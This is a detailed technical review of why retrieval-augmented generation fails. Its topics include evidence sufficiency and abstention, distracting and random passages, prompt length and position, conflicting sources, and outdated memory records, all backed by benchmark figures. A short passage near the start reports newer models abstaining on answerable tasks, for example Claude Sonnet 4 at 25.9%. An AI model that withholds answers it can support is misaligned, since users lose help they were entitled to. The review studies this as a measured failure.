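Gemma 2 27B behaved roughly the same way in both studies. On Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled pairs, it answered 44.2% of the questions that lacked sufficient context and declined 3.2% of those that had it. Step-by-step reasoning made most Qwen models more willing to answer without evidence, but made Qwen3.5 9B less willing. No model made the right choice on both versions of a question more than 75% of the time.

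Some newer models still abstain too often. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the tasks for which it had enough information, the highest rate among the models tested, and Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 21.3%. The same Llama model abstained on only 8.7% in Zhang and colleagues' test, so these rates depend heavily on the questions and instructions.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

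A sufficiency label marks the whole context as enough or not enough, which is crude for a long answer that gets some points right. *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate model, Llama 3 70B, to split the generated answer and the reference answer into individual claims and check which texts support each one.

Suppose the reference answer contains four claims, and the retrieved chunks support three of them. Claim recall, which measures the search, is 3/4. If the model's answer includes two of those three claims, its context utilisation is 2/3. Suppose the model's answer also makes three claims that are not in the reference. Two come from a chunk that supports a reference claim, so they count as noise from a relevant chunk. The third appears in no chunk, so it counts as a hallucination.

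Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. With GPT-4 as the answering model, replacing BM25 with the embedding model E5-Mistral raised claim recall, the share of the correct answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, from 74.0% to 83.5%. GPT-4 used about the same share of the supported claims with either retriever, 61.4% with BM25 and 60.4% with E5-Mistral.

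Most claims that were missing from the reference came from relevant chunks. With E5-Mistral, these made up 28.9% of GPT-4's claims, compared with 3.5% from irrelevant chunks and 5.7% found in no chunk. These figures probably overstate the errors, since RagChecker counts even true details as incorrect if they are missing from the reference. As a check on RagChecker, two people compared each of 280 pairs of answers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with their overall preferences, compared with 0.48 for the best rival metric. The correlation between the two people was 0.70.

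### Evidence cut from the prompt, and how many chunks to retrieve

The answer can also be lost after the search finds it, when the step that fits chunks into the prompt leaves it out. Muthyam calls this a packing failure, and it corresponds to Barnett and colleagues' "not in context". Muthyam's pipeline limited retrieved text to 452 tokens and used Google's small FLAN-T5-base to answer. The table averages over chunk sizes and over runs with and without reranking.

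| Chunks retrieved | Search found the right paragraph | Answer text in the final prompt | Exactly correct answers | Word-overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.426 |

Most of the gap between the second and third columns probably arose because the search returned a chunk from the right paragraph that did not contain the answer. Packing cannot explain the 2.7-point gap at two chunks, since two chunks of at most 140 tokens always fit in the budget. The gap was 3.8 points at five chunks, so packing may account for only about one question in a hundred.

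The model's losses were much larger. With three chunks, at least 27% of the questions had the answer in the prompt but did not get an exactly correct reply. With five chunks, it was at least 43%. Muthyam suggests that the extra text diluted the model's attention, though he also mentions truncation. The results for individual chunk sizes point towards truncation. With 140-token chunks, the score rose from 0.322 at four chunks to 0.524 at five, a reversal that gradual distraction would not normally cause. Near the model's input limit, small differences in how the chunks were packed could determine whether the question itself was cut off.

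Larger models do not show the same peak. When Ru and colleagues raised the number of chunks from 5 to 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, but the F1 score for whole answers rose only from 51.7 to 53.4. Answer quality also did not fall in DeclineCraft between five and ten chunks.

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested models on the news questions that Tian and colleagues had used for RAGExplorer. They required the models to cite the lines that support each answer, which helps show whether the search missed the evidence or the model ignored it. The search returned at least one needed chunk far more reliably than all of them, which is a reason to search deeper when a question needs several facts. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that search, not reading, limited the results, but their sample had only 50 questions. The comparison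 also favoured reading, because the models without search received every needed article and just 20 others, while the search had to cover all 609 articles.

### What a sufficiency label leaves unexplained

When the context is labeled sufficient but the answer is wrong, the label does not explain the error. The model may have misread the passage, miscalculated, or followed a distracting passage next to the right one. Joren and colleagues found the cause hard to determine in a substantial number of these cases. In others, the model had followed its source, which differed from the reference answer.

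The test is particularly weak on contradictions. Joren and colleagues say that a contradictory context may be insufficient, but their prompt for Gemini does not mention contradictions. FLAMe splits the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any one piece is, so a contradiction in another piece cannot change the label. FLAMe can also wrongly label a context insufficient when the answer needs facts from two pieces.

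A single false passage can also pass the test. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. The altered passage is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports an answer of the right kind. Small models instructed to abstain often answered from such passages anyway.

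Human annotations avoid the labeller's mistakes but introduce others. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) treats evidence as sufficient if it includes a complete set of passages that annotators marked, but annotators seldom mark every useful passage. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) found contexts labelled insufficient that contained a nearly word-for-word copy of a marked document, filed under a different identifier. Better search can increase this mislabelling by finding more good passages that nobody marked.

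An insufficient label also does not show which earlier step failed. Applying the test to both the full list of search results and the final prompt would separate packing losses from earlier ones, much as RAGExplorer does with marked evidence sentences. But it would not distinguish a ranking error from a badly cut document or a missing one.

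## Distracting passages and how their effect is measured

A model can receive enough text to answer a question and still answer incorrectly because of another passage in the prompt. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly an irrelevant passage does this, giving each passage a score between 0 and 1. Earlier studies had sorted irrelevant passages into random and distracting ones. The scores allowed a finer comparison of search methods, models and kinds of text.

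### A score for distraction

The score comes from a prompt with one question and one passage that doesn't answer it. The instructions tell the model to answer only from the passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of passage p on question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A model gives every possible next token a probability, so the software can read the probability that the reply starts with the first token of "NO-RESPONSE" without generating any text. If that probability is 0.05, the distracting effect is 0.95.

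One test question asks when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. Search returned a passage about a later English version that reached the network in September 2007. This passage had a distraction score of 1.00 for all seven models that Amiraz and colleagues tested. A passage about negotiations with broadcasters in Southeast Asia scored between 0 and 0.14.

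The score doesn't measure whether the answer is wrong, and a passage also scores high if the model ignores the instruction and answers from its training. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so they treat the score as a way to rank passages for the same question. But some of their experiments use fixed cutoffs, calling distracting passages "hard" above 0.8 and "weak" below 0.2. Those cutoffs are doubtful for the smallest Falcon model, which often answered regardless of what the passage contained.

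### Finding and writing irrelevant passages

The score is meaningful only if the passage lacks the answer, so Amiraz and colleagues removed every passage that contained the reference answer word for word. They also removed any passage that implied the statement "the answer to [question] is [answer]", as judged by a model trained to detect whether one text implies another.

The 4,700 questions came from four public sets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Some of the irrelevant passages came from an embedding search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker. Others came from a modified search that subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's, so that it looks for text related to the question but not to the answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest, in four kinds:

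- Related topic: the passage is close to the subject but lacks the answer. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it gives his eldest son's.
- Hypothetical: the passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different. For a question about the traditional gift for a fifth anniversary, it describes ancient Roman couples going on a hunting trip.
- Negation: the passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it, for example by calling it a misconception that students pay no tax on their earnings.
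- Modal statement: the passage offers a wrong answer as a possibility, for example that the builders of the pyramids may have used a sloping embankment of brick and earth.

Seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, then scored the passages. Among the written passages, modal statements distracted the models most on average and related-topic passages least, possibly because a modal statement offers an answer to the question itself, while the related-topic passage about Lincoln's son names a different person. Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but another method produced a more distracting one for about 48% of the questions.

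The passages ranked in a similar order across models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that distraction depends much more on the passage than on the model. The size of the effect can still vary a great deal between models. For a question about the first airbag in a car, a passage on airbag patents from the 1950s scored 0.95 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 0.00 with the 7-billion-parameter version. In all three families, the 3-billion-parameter models were easier to distract than the larger ones.

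### Accuracy beside the gold passage

A high score shows that a passage can lead a model to answer when it doesn't have the right passage. To test the effect when the right passage is also present, Amiraz and colleagues gave the models the gold passage from Natural Questions, either alone or with one distracting passage. They tried the two passages in both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone, then how many percentage points this fell with each kind of distracting passage.

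| Model | Correct with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distracting passage | Points lost to a hard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Adding one hard distracting passage lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points. Every prompt contained the gold evidence, so these are use failures, which higher search recall could not have prevented. The 70-billion-parameter model had the smallest drop, but it was not much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

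One question was which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The answer in the gold passage was *Honeysuckle Rose*. Falcon 3 3B instead answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the film named in the distracting passage, even though that passage also described the attribution as a misconception. The *One Piece* passage contained no false statement, but Llama 3.2 3B used its date even though the correct one was in the prompt. Passages like these come close to conflicting context, since a careless reader could take them as support for a different answer.

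### Why better search can bring worse distractors

With every search method that Amiraz and colleagues tried, irrelevant passages near the top of the list distracted the model more than those further down. Adding a reranker increased the average distracting effect in the top five positions.

A search system ranks passages by how well they seem to match the question, so the irrelevant passages near the top are the ones that most resemble an answer. That resemblance can also lead the answering model to use them. A weak search returns many irrelevant passages, but the model can easily dismiss most of them because they are only loosely related to the question. Improving the search reduces their number, but those that remain are more closely related to the question. A reranker compares passages with the question more strictly, so the irrelevant passages it still ranks highly are harder to tell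 from relevant ones.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested BM25 and an embedding model, each with and without a reranker. They likewise found that the pipelines that retrieved more relevant passages also retrieved more distracting ones. With embedding search, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distracting passage in the top ten results.

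Better search still gave better answers. Given five passages in ranked order, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly with BM25, 59.3% with BM25 and a reranker, 68.0% with embedding search and 68.5% with embedding search and a reranker. The extra distraction may be one reason the reranker added so little to embedding search, but these totals can't show how much distraction contributed.

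Some of the measured distraction could also come from mislabelled passages. If the filter fails to recognise a passage that answers the question in unexpected words, a model that correctly uses it appears to be distracted. Better search can make this more common. The accuracy losses in the table above are better evidence of harm, because an answer drawn from such a passage would usually count as correct.

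### Do random passages help?

Earlier, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that random passages could improve answers. They gave four small models the gold passage for each of 10,000 questions from Google searches, along with either distracting or random Wikipedia passages.

Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, answered 56.4% of the questions correctly when given only the gold passage. Adding one distracting passage before the gold passage lowered accuracy to 42.8%, while adding fourteen random passages there raised it to 58.6%. When the gold passage came first, far from the question, adding fourteen random passages after it lowered accuracy to 35.3%.

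The study's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35%, comes from a test that used real search results instead of a guaranteed gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly from four retrieved passages and 25.3% after the researchers added fifteen random ones. Adding strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that noise might keep the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, which can produce degenerate text.

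Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and then looked for another explanation. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to output "NO-RES" if it found no answer. The software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. The revised setup removed both instructions from the prompt, used each model's own chat format, and allowed replies of up to 100 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the gold passage was next to the question.

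| Model | Original setup, gold only | Original, with 14 random passages | Revised setup, gold only | Revised, with 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3's large gain in the original setup came from a formatting fault. Given only the gold passage, it produced placeholder text in nearly three-quarters of its replies, such as a row of underscores followed by a note about the length limit. Adding passages made such replies less frequent. In the revised setup, random passages lowered every model's score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With another prompt that asked for short answers and let the model say it was unsure, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points, but no other model clearly benefited.

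The original setup may also have exaggerated the harm of distracting passages. In a 2024 test, Llama 2 lost 13.6 points to a single distracting passage, more than any model in Amiraz and colleagues' test lost to a passage chosen for being hard. Mazuryk and colleagues tested only random passages in their revised setup, so they didn't check whether it changes the effect of distracting ones.

Larger models that reason step by step before answering are affected too. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added either a random document or a misleading one that a language model had written for the question. On the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% with neither document, 85.0% with the random one and 37.4% with the misleading one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3% in the same three conditions.

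Random passages are usually much less harmful than distracting ones, but they can be worse, so there is little reason to add them on purpose. On a set of questions about news articles, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70.0% to 41.0% with a random document, but only to 63.3% with a misleading one.

### Training models to resist distraction

Amiraz and colleagues used their scores to build training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. For the "hard" training set, they chose the most distracting passages, and half of the examples also contained a relevant passage. Two comparison sets used the top five search results, one with a reranker and one without.

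The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 7.5%. The largest gain in the results is 7.6 percentage points, from 42.1% to 49.7%, for the 3-billion-parameter model on WebQuestions. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 2.5 points on three question sets and lost 0.8 points on the fourth.

Most of the improvement came on questions for which no passage held the answer. On WebQuestions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0% on those questions, but only from 55.1% to 58.7% when a relevant passage was present. The model had mainly become better at ignoring the passages and answering from its training. That helps with general knowledge but not with a company's internal documents, where the model should decline to answer if no passage holds the answer.

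When the prompt included a relevant passage, the larger model scored 0.2 to 3.9 points lower on all four sets after training on hard passages than after the better of the two comparison trainings. On Natural Questions, it scored 59.8% after training on hard passages and 63.2% after training on reranked results.

The test also favoured the hard training set, since a third of the test prompts used passages selected by the same method. On prompts with ordinary search results, the larger model scored 0.4 to 3.2 points lower on all four question sets after the hard training than after ordinary training. The hard training may still be worthwhile for a system whose search often returns hard distracting passages.

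When Lee and colleagues used plain fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B on questions with and without distracting text, its average score on 11 tasks with misleading passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older abilities. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of giving examples to copy, raised the average to 31.5. Adding a reward for identifying the helpful text during reasoning raised it to 33.4.

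### Position in the prompt

The order of the passages can also affect accuracy. In their 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues named the tendency of models to use information at the beginning or end of a prompt and overlook information in the middle. The 2024 experiments on noise showed a large effect of this kind in Llama 2. With 18 distracting passages, its accuracy was 37.8% when the gold passage was next to the question, 23.5% when it was furthest away and 18.0% when it was in the middle.

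In a 2025 study, Cuconasu and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen 2.5 7B. They put one relevant passage among four weak distracting ones and moved it through the five positions. Accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% and was highest when the relevant passage was at either end. The model was also more easily distracted by passages at the ends. Replacing one of the weak passages with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points when the hard passage was in the middle and about 7 when it was last.

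In real pipelines, moving the highest-ranked passages to the ends of the context made almost no difference to accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues compared five ways of ordering the top five passages, using four models, and no ordering was significantly better than a random one. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. They think this is because the highest-ranked passages include both the most relevant and the most distracting ones, so moving them to a favoured position strengthens the effect of both.

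### Length

"Context rot" is a decline in accuracy as prompts get much longer. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in evidence against very long prompts.

The main test hides one sentence in a long text and asks about it. In one version, the sentence gives the best writing tip the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers also wrote four distracting sentences, in which the tip came from a professor, was the worst advice, dated from high school, or no longer seemed good to the narrator. Adding one of these lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The harm grew as the text got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident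 wrong one. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference.

Accuracy also fell with length when there were no distracting sentences, and Chroma attributes this to length itself. But the researchers chose writing advice as the subject because it was a common theme in the essays they used as filler. Although they checked that the essays did not answer the question, a longer text still contained more passages on the same subject.

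Chroma's other comparison used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for past conversations. Models did much better when they received only the relevant excerpts, about 300 tokens, than when they received the whole history, about 113,000 tokens. The result supports selecting text before answering, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from length and how much from distraction, because the full histories also contained some distracting passages that looked relevant.

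Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared different kinds of filler in texts of the same length. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the question asked for that code. Qwen2.5 1.5B remained at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens when the filler was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above when the filler was similar statements about codes. Most of that loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing, which makes them conflicting context. Statements that gave codes for other things did little harm in the shorter texts, where Liu could measure their effect separately.

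The way a model distributes its attention gives a possible explanation. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and the shares that it gives them add up to 1. If the evidence has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the evidence receives this share:

e^s / (e^s + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

If one evidence token has an attention score of 10 and 1,000 filler tokens each score 0, softmax gives the evidence 22,026 / 23,026, or 96%, of the attention weight. Adding one more token with a score of 10 cuts this share to 49%, so one close competitor reduces it more than 1,000 unrelated tokens do.

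Liu compared this share with the models' errors in 126,473 trials on five small models. The logarithm of the share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the drop in performance, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%. The relationship was much weaker in texts without a rival code, where losses were small. Liu did not change the attention directly, so the relationship is a correlation. Length alone can also lower performance in other tasks. On multiple-choice exam questions, padding the prompt with blank space up to 4,096 tokens lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

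*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varies both length and distraction with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B. The filler consists of easy distracting passages, with a share of them replaced by hard ones. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Share of hard passages | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
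| 2% | 89.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 82.0 |
| 5% | 90.0 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 76.0 |
| 10% | 89.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

Without hard passages, making the prompt 32 times as long lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The number of hard passages matters more than their share. Ten percent of 32,000 tokens, 5% of 64,000 and 2% of 128,000 all amount to roughly 3,000 tokens of hard text, and accuracy was 80.0%, 82.5% and 82.0%, respectively. The scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per condition, so differences of this size could be chance. When the filler was random Wikipedia passages, going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 6 points even with no hard passages, so length also had some effect.

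*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) also found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell as hard distracting text was added, though with only ten trials per condition. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and the stronger models released since may lose less accuracy. For a RAG system, the results suggest that removing near misses from the prompt matters more than shortening it. This fits the DeclineCraft result, where doubling the number of chunks to ten slightly raised accuracy.

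### Inside the model

Accuracy figures show that distracting passages do harm, but not what happens inside the model. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces how information moves through Llama 3 8B as it answers. The model processes text in layers, and each token has an internal representation at every layer. For each answer, Guo and colleagues built an attribution graph, whose nodes are these representations and whose links show how much one contributes to another.

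To calculate the links, they replaced part of each layer with a simplified substitute and held the attention shares fixed, so the links describe an approximation of the model. These changes make the contributions add up, which lets the software divide the credit for an answer among the earlier representations.

One study compared graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of multi-step questions. The graphs for right answers had longer chains of contributions and more links between tokens than those for wrong answers, and their influence was spread over more points. Right answers also relied more on the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18 of the model's 32. A classifier trained on the graphs was about 11.5% more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones than asking the model whether its own answer was correct.

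This comparison includes every kind of wrong answer. Some prompts may have lacked the needed evidence, and harder questions may produce shallower graphs regardless of the passages. Guo and colleagues therefore also built a set of 667 MuSiQue questions whose prompts mix supporting and irrelevant passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the influence in the early layers passed between the tokens of the question. When it answered wrongly, more passed directly from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on text that resembles the question before it has fully processed what the question asks.

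They tested this interpretation by changing the attention shares while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the retrieved passages. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the partial answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. The paper reports this as a 9% improvement, relative to the starting score.

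The gain is some evidence that early reliance on the passages causes errors. But all three changes were applied together, so we can't tell whether the model needed to attend more to the question or less to the passages. A more direct test would give the model the same question and gold passage twice, once with a weak distracting passage and once with a hard one, and compare the two graphs. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty couldn't explain any difference between them.

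## Conflicting passages and outdated memories

In Liu's tests with secret codes, the most harmful filler was a statement that gave a different code for the same thing. A system can safely drop a passage that doesn't answer the question, but when two passages give different answers, it has to choose between them, report both, or work out that one is out of date.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the usual classification. In an inter-context conflict, retrieved passages contradict each other. In a context-memory conflict, a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, so "memory" here means the model's parameters, not a memory system's records. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, and its answers change with the wording of a question. For stored facts, it helps to separate the case where two records hold an old and a new version of the same fact.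 Both were true when the system saved them, and their dates usually show which to use.

### What each conflict calls for

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that a system must identify why its sources differ before it can answer well. They sorted real search results into five categories and defined a suitable type of answer for each.

| Category | Example question | What a good answer does | Questions |
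|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answers directly, without suggesting doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Gives the newest figure and may mention older ones | 62 |
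| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the wrong source | 5 |

Sources are complementary when one person could agree with all of them at once, such as a report that buses are faster than cars in one city and a report that they are slower in another. Recommendations for and against fasting for the same patient conflict.

The 458 questions came from existing sets that tend to produce contradictory search results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each question after reading an average of nine Google results, and settled disagreements by discussion. A third expert reviewed the outcome. The annotators could also consult answers that Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from each result alone, which made differences between sources quicker to spot but may have steered the annotators towards the differences that appeared in Gemini's answers.

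Cattan and colleagues count 65% of the questions as conflicting, but that figure includes complementary questions, whose sources are compatible by definition. The sources contradict one another in 182 questions, or 40%. Neither figure measures how common conflicts are in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose questions likely to produce them.

Models were mediocre at identifying the type of conflict. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 65.3% of the time and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1%, while always choosing "no conflict" would be right 35% of the time.

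Naming the category still improved the answers. On average, the models answered in the way the category calls for in 64% of cases with an ordinary RAG prompt, and in 74% when they first named the category and then answered with that label in the prompt. With the annotators' label instead, the average was 89%. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, in percent.

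| Category | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Annotators' label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Nearly all of the gain from naming the type of conflict came from disputed questions, where the model had tended to present only one side or strongly favor it. Answers involving outdated information improved much less, even with the annotators' label. A common mistake in these answers was to hedge, for example by presenting an old count of visitors to the International Space Station as a competing answer to the new one.

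Naming the category had little effect on which facts the answers contained. On the 228 questions with a single right answer, 86% to 94% of responses included it, whichever prompt the model received. One response about *Prison Break* gave the right premiere date but also treated a mistaken source as reliable, adding that the season "was released" on the date of its finale.

An LLM judge scored the style of the answers and agreed with people on 89% of a sample of 100. Its instructions differed by category, so a model given the annotators' label had a strong hint about the scoring criteria. This makes 89% an upper limit that a working system is unlikely to reach.

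### Ambiguity, misinformation and noise together

The passages returned by a single search can have several of these problems at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset built to test this. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers, and one to three passages support each answer. When a question has more than one valid answer, it is usually because several people or things share a name. For each question, the researchers also added up to two passages in which they replaced the right answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant or poor-quality passages. Each question has 5.5 passages on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

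One question asks when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor Michael I. Jordan in 1956, while an altered passage gives 1998. A correct response must include both real years and leave out the false one. The table shows the percentage of responses that met this standard.

| Model | No passages | All passages in one prompt | Debate between copies of the model |
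|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.2 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

In the debate, a separate copy of the model reads each passage and proposes an answer. Another model call summarises the proposals, and the copies may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. This keeps a valid answer that appears in only one passage from being lost among the others. The debate gained 2 to 6 points on RAMDocs but used up to about 20 model calls per question instead of one.

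The strict score doesn't show whether a response failed by omitting a valid answer or by including a false one. Two smaller experiments with Llama 3.3 separate these causes. In the first, each of 200 questions had two valid answers and no false or irrelevant passages. Accuracy fell by up to 8% with the single prompt when one answer had three supporting passages and the other had one. In the second, each of two valid answers had one supporting passage, and adding up to three false passages cut accuracy by 46%. Models therefore seem to favor answers that more passages support, which is unreliable when copies of one mistake outnumber the correct source.

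A careful reader can tell that 1963 and 1956 belong to different men, but if two passages give different birth years for the same man, only outside knowledge or a judgement about the sources can settle which is right. RAMDocs also contains far more misinformation than ordinary search results seem to. Cattan and colleagues found only 5 cases in 458, so the 46% drop matters most for collections that anyone can edit or that someone may try to poison.

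### When a passage contradicts the model's training

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested how models respond to passages that contradict their training by putting one false sentence, such as the wrong director for a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the prompt announced that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that setting, all five models in the study were less likely to follow the false sentence on famous facts than on obscure ones. Instructing models to use their own knowledge cut the rate far more, to between 6% and 71% depending on the model. Whether a passage conflicts with what a model has learned depends on the model, so *ReCon* (2026) first asks each model the question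 without any passages. In a RAG system, following the passage is useful when a company's documents are more current than the model's training, but it also means that the model will usually accept a single outdated document.

### Why similarity search cannot tell old from new

A memory system that only adds records keeps both "Dan likes pizza", an example from Garg and colleagues, and the later statement that Dan now hates it. A system that revises its records also keeps both if it doesn't match the new statement to the existing record. Some systems keep the old record on purpose, because a user may ask what Dan used to like.

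A search for "Does Dan like pizza?" compares the question with the text of each record. Both records mention Dan and pizza, so both score highly. Neither cosine similarity nor BM25 accounts for a record's save date unless developers add it to the calculation, so small differences in wording decide which record comes first.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested whether search ranks the current version of a fact above outdated ones, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rides for. The store held every version, and each question asked for the current one. Embedding search ranked an outdated version first on 53% of the 468 test questions and the current version first on 46%. Each fact had about two versions, so the search did no better than picking one at random. BM25 ranked an outdated version first on 59% of the questions.

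Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version was usually still in the prompt. The table shows, in percent, how Qwen 2.5 14B answered from the top five results under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Current version ranked first | Old and new versions both in top five | Correct, no dates shown | Correct, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
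| Embedding search, all versions kept | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 95.9 |
| The same, best two sorted by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 95.7 |
| Match by name, newest first, all versions kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 98.3 |
| Match by name, newest first, old versions overwritten | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |

The last two arrangements returned the same top result for every question, so the 65.6-point gap without dates comes entirely from the other four results. Recall@5 does not detect this problem because it measures only whether the right record is among the five results, and it even favours the arrangement that keeps everything. A second model, GLM-4.6, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap of 29.5 points.

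Sorting by date lowered Qwen's score by 22.9 points, apparently because of the position of the results in the prompt. When Murshed reversed the order of the same results, sorting by date raised the score by 13.9 points. Order made no difference when the prompt contained only one version.

Showing the year next to each statement is the easiest fix when the dates are reliable, and it nearly closed the gap. But neither of the two Mem0 releases that Murshed tested returns a date showing when a memory was valid. Graphiti, which stores memories as a network of dated facts, marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and ranked the current version first on only 34.7% of 150 test questions. Ranking the valid facts first raised this to 83.3%.

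Murshed's sentences follow templates that repeat each person's full name, which makes versions of a fact easy to match. Many vector stores treat a new statement as an update if it is similar enough to an old one. This method ranked the current version first 85.9% of the time with full names, but 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Real conversations also use pronouns and nicknames, which probably make matching even harder.

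### Changes that the user never states

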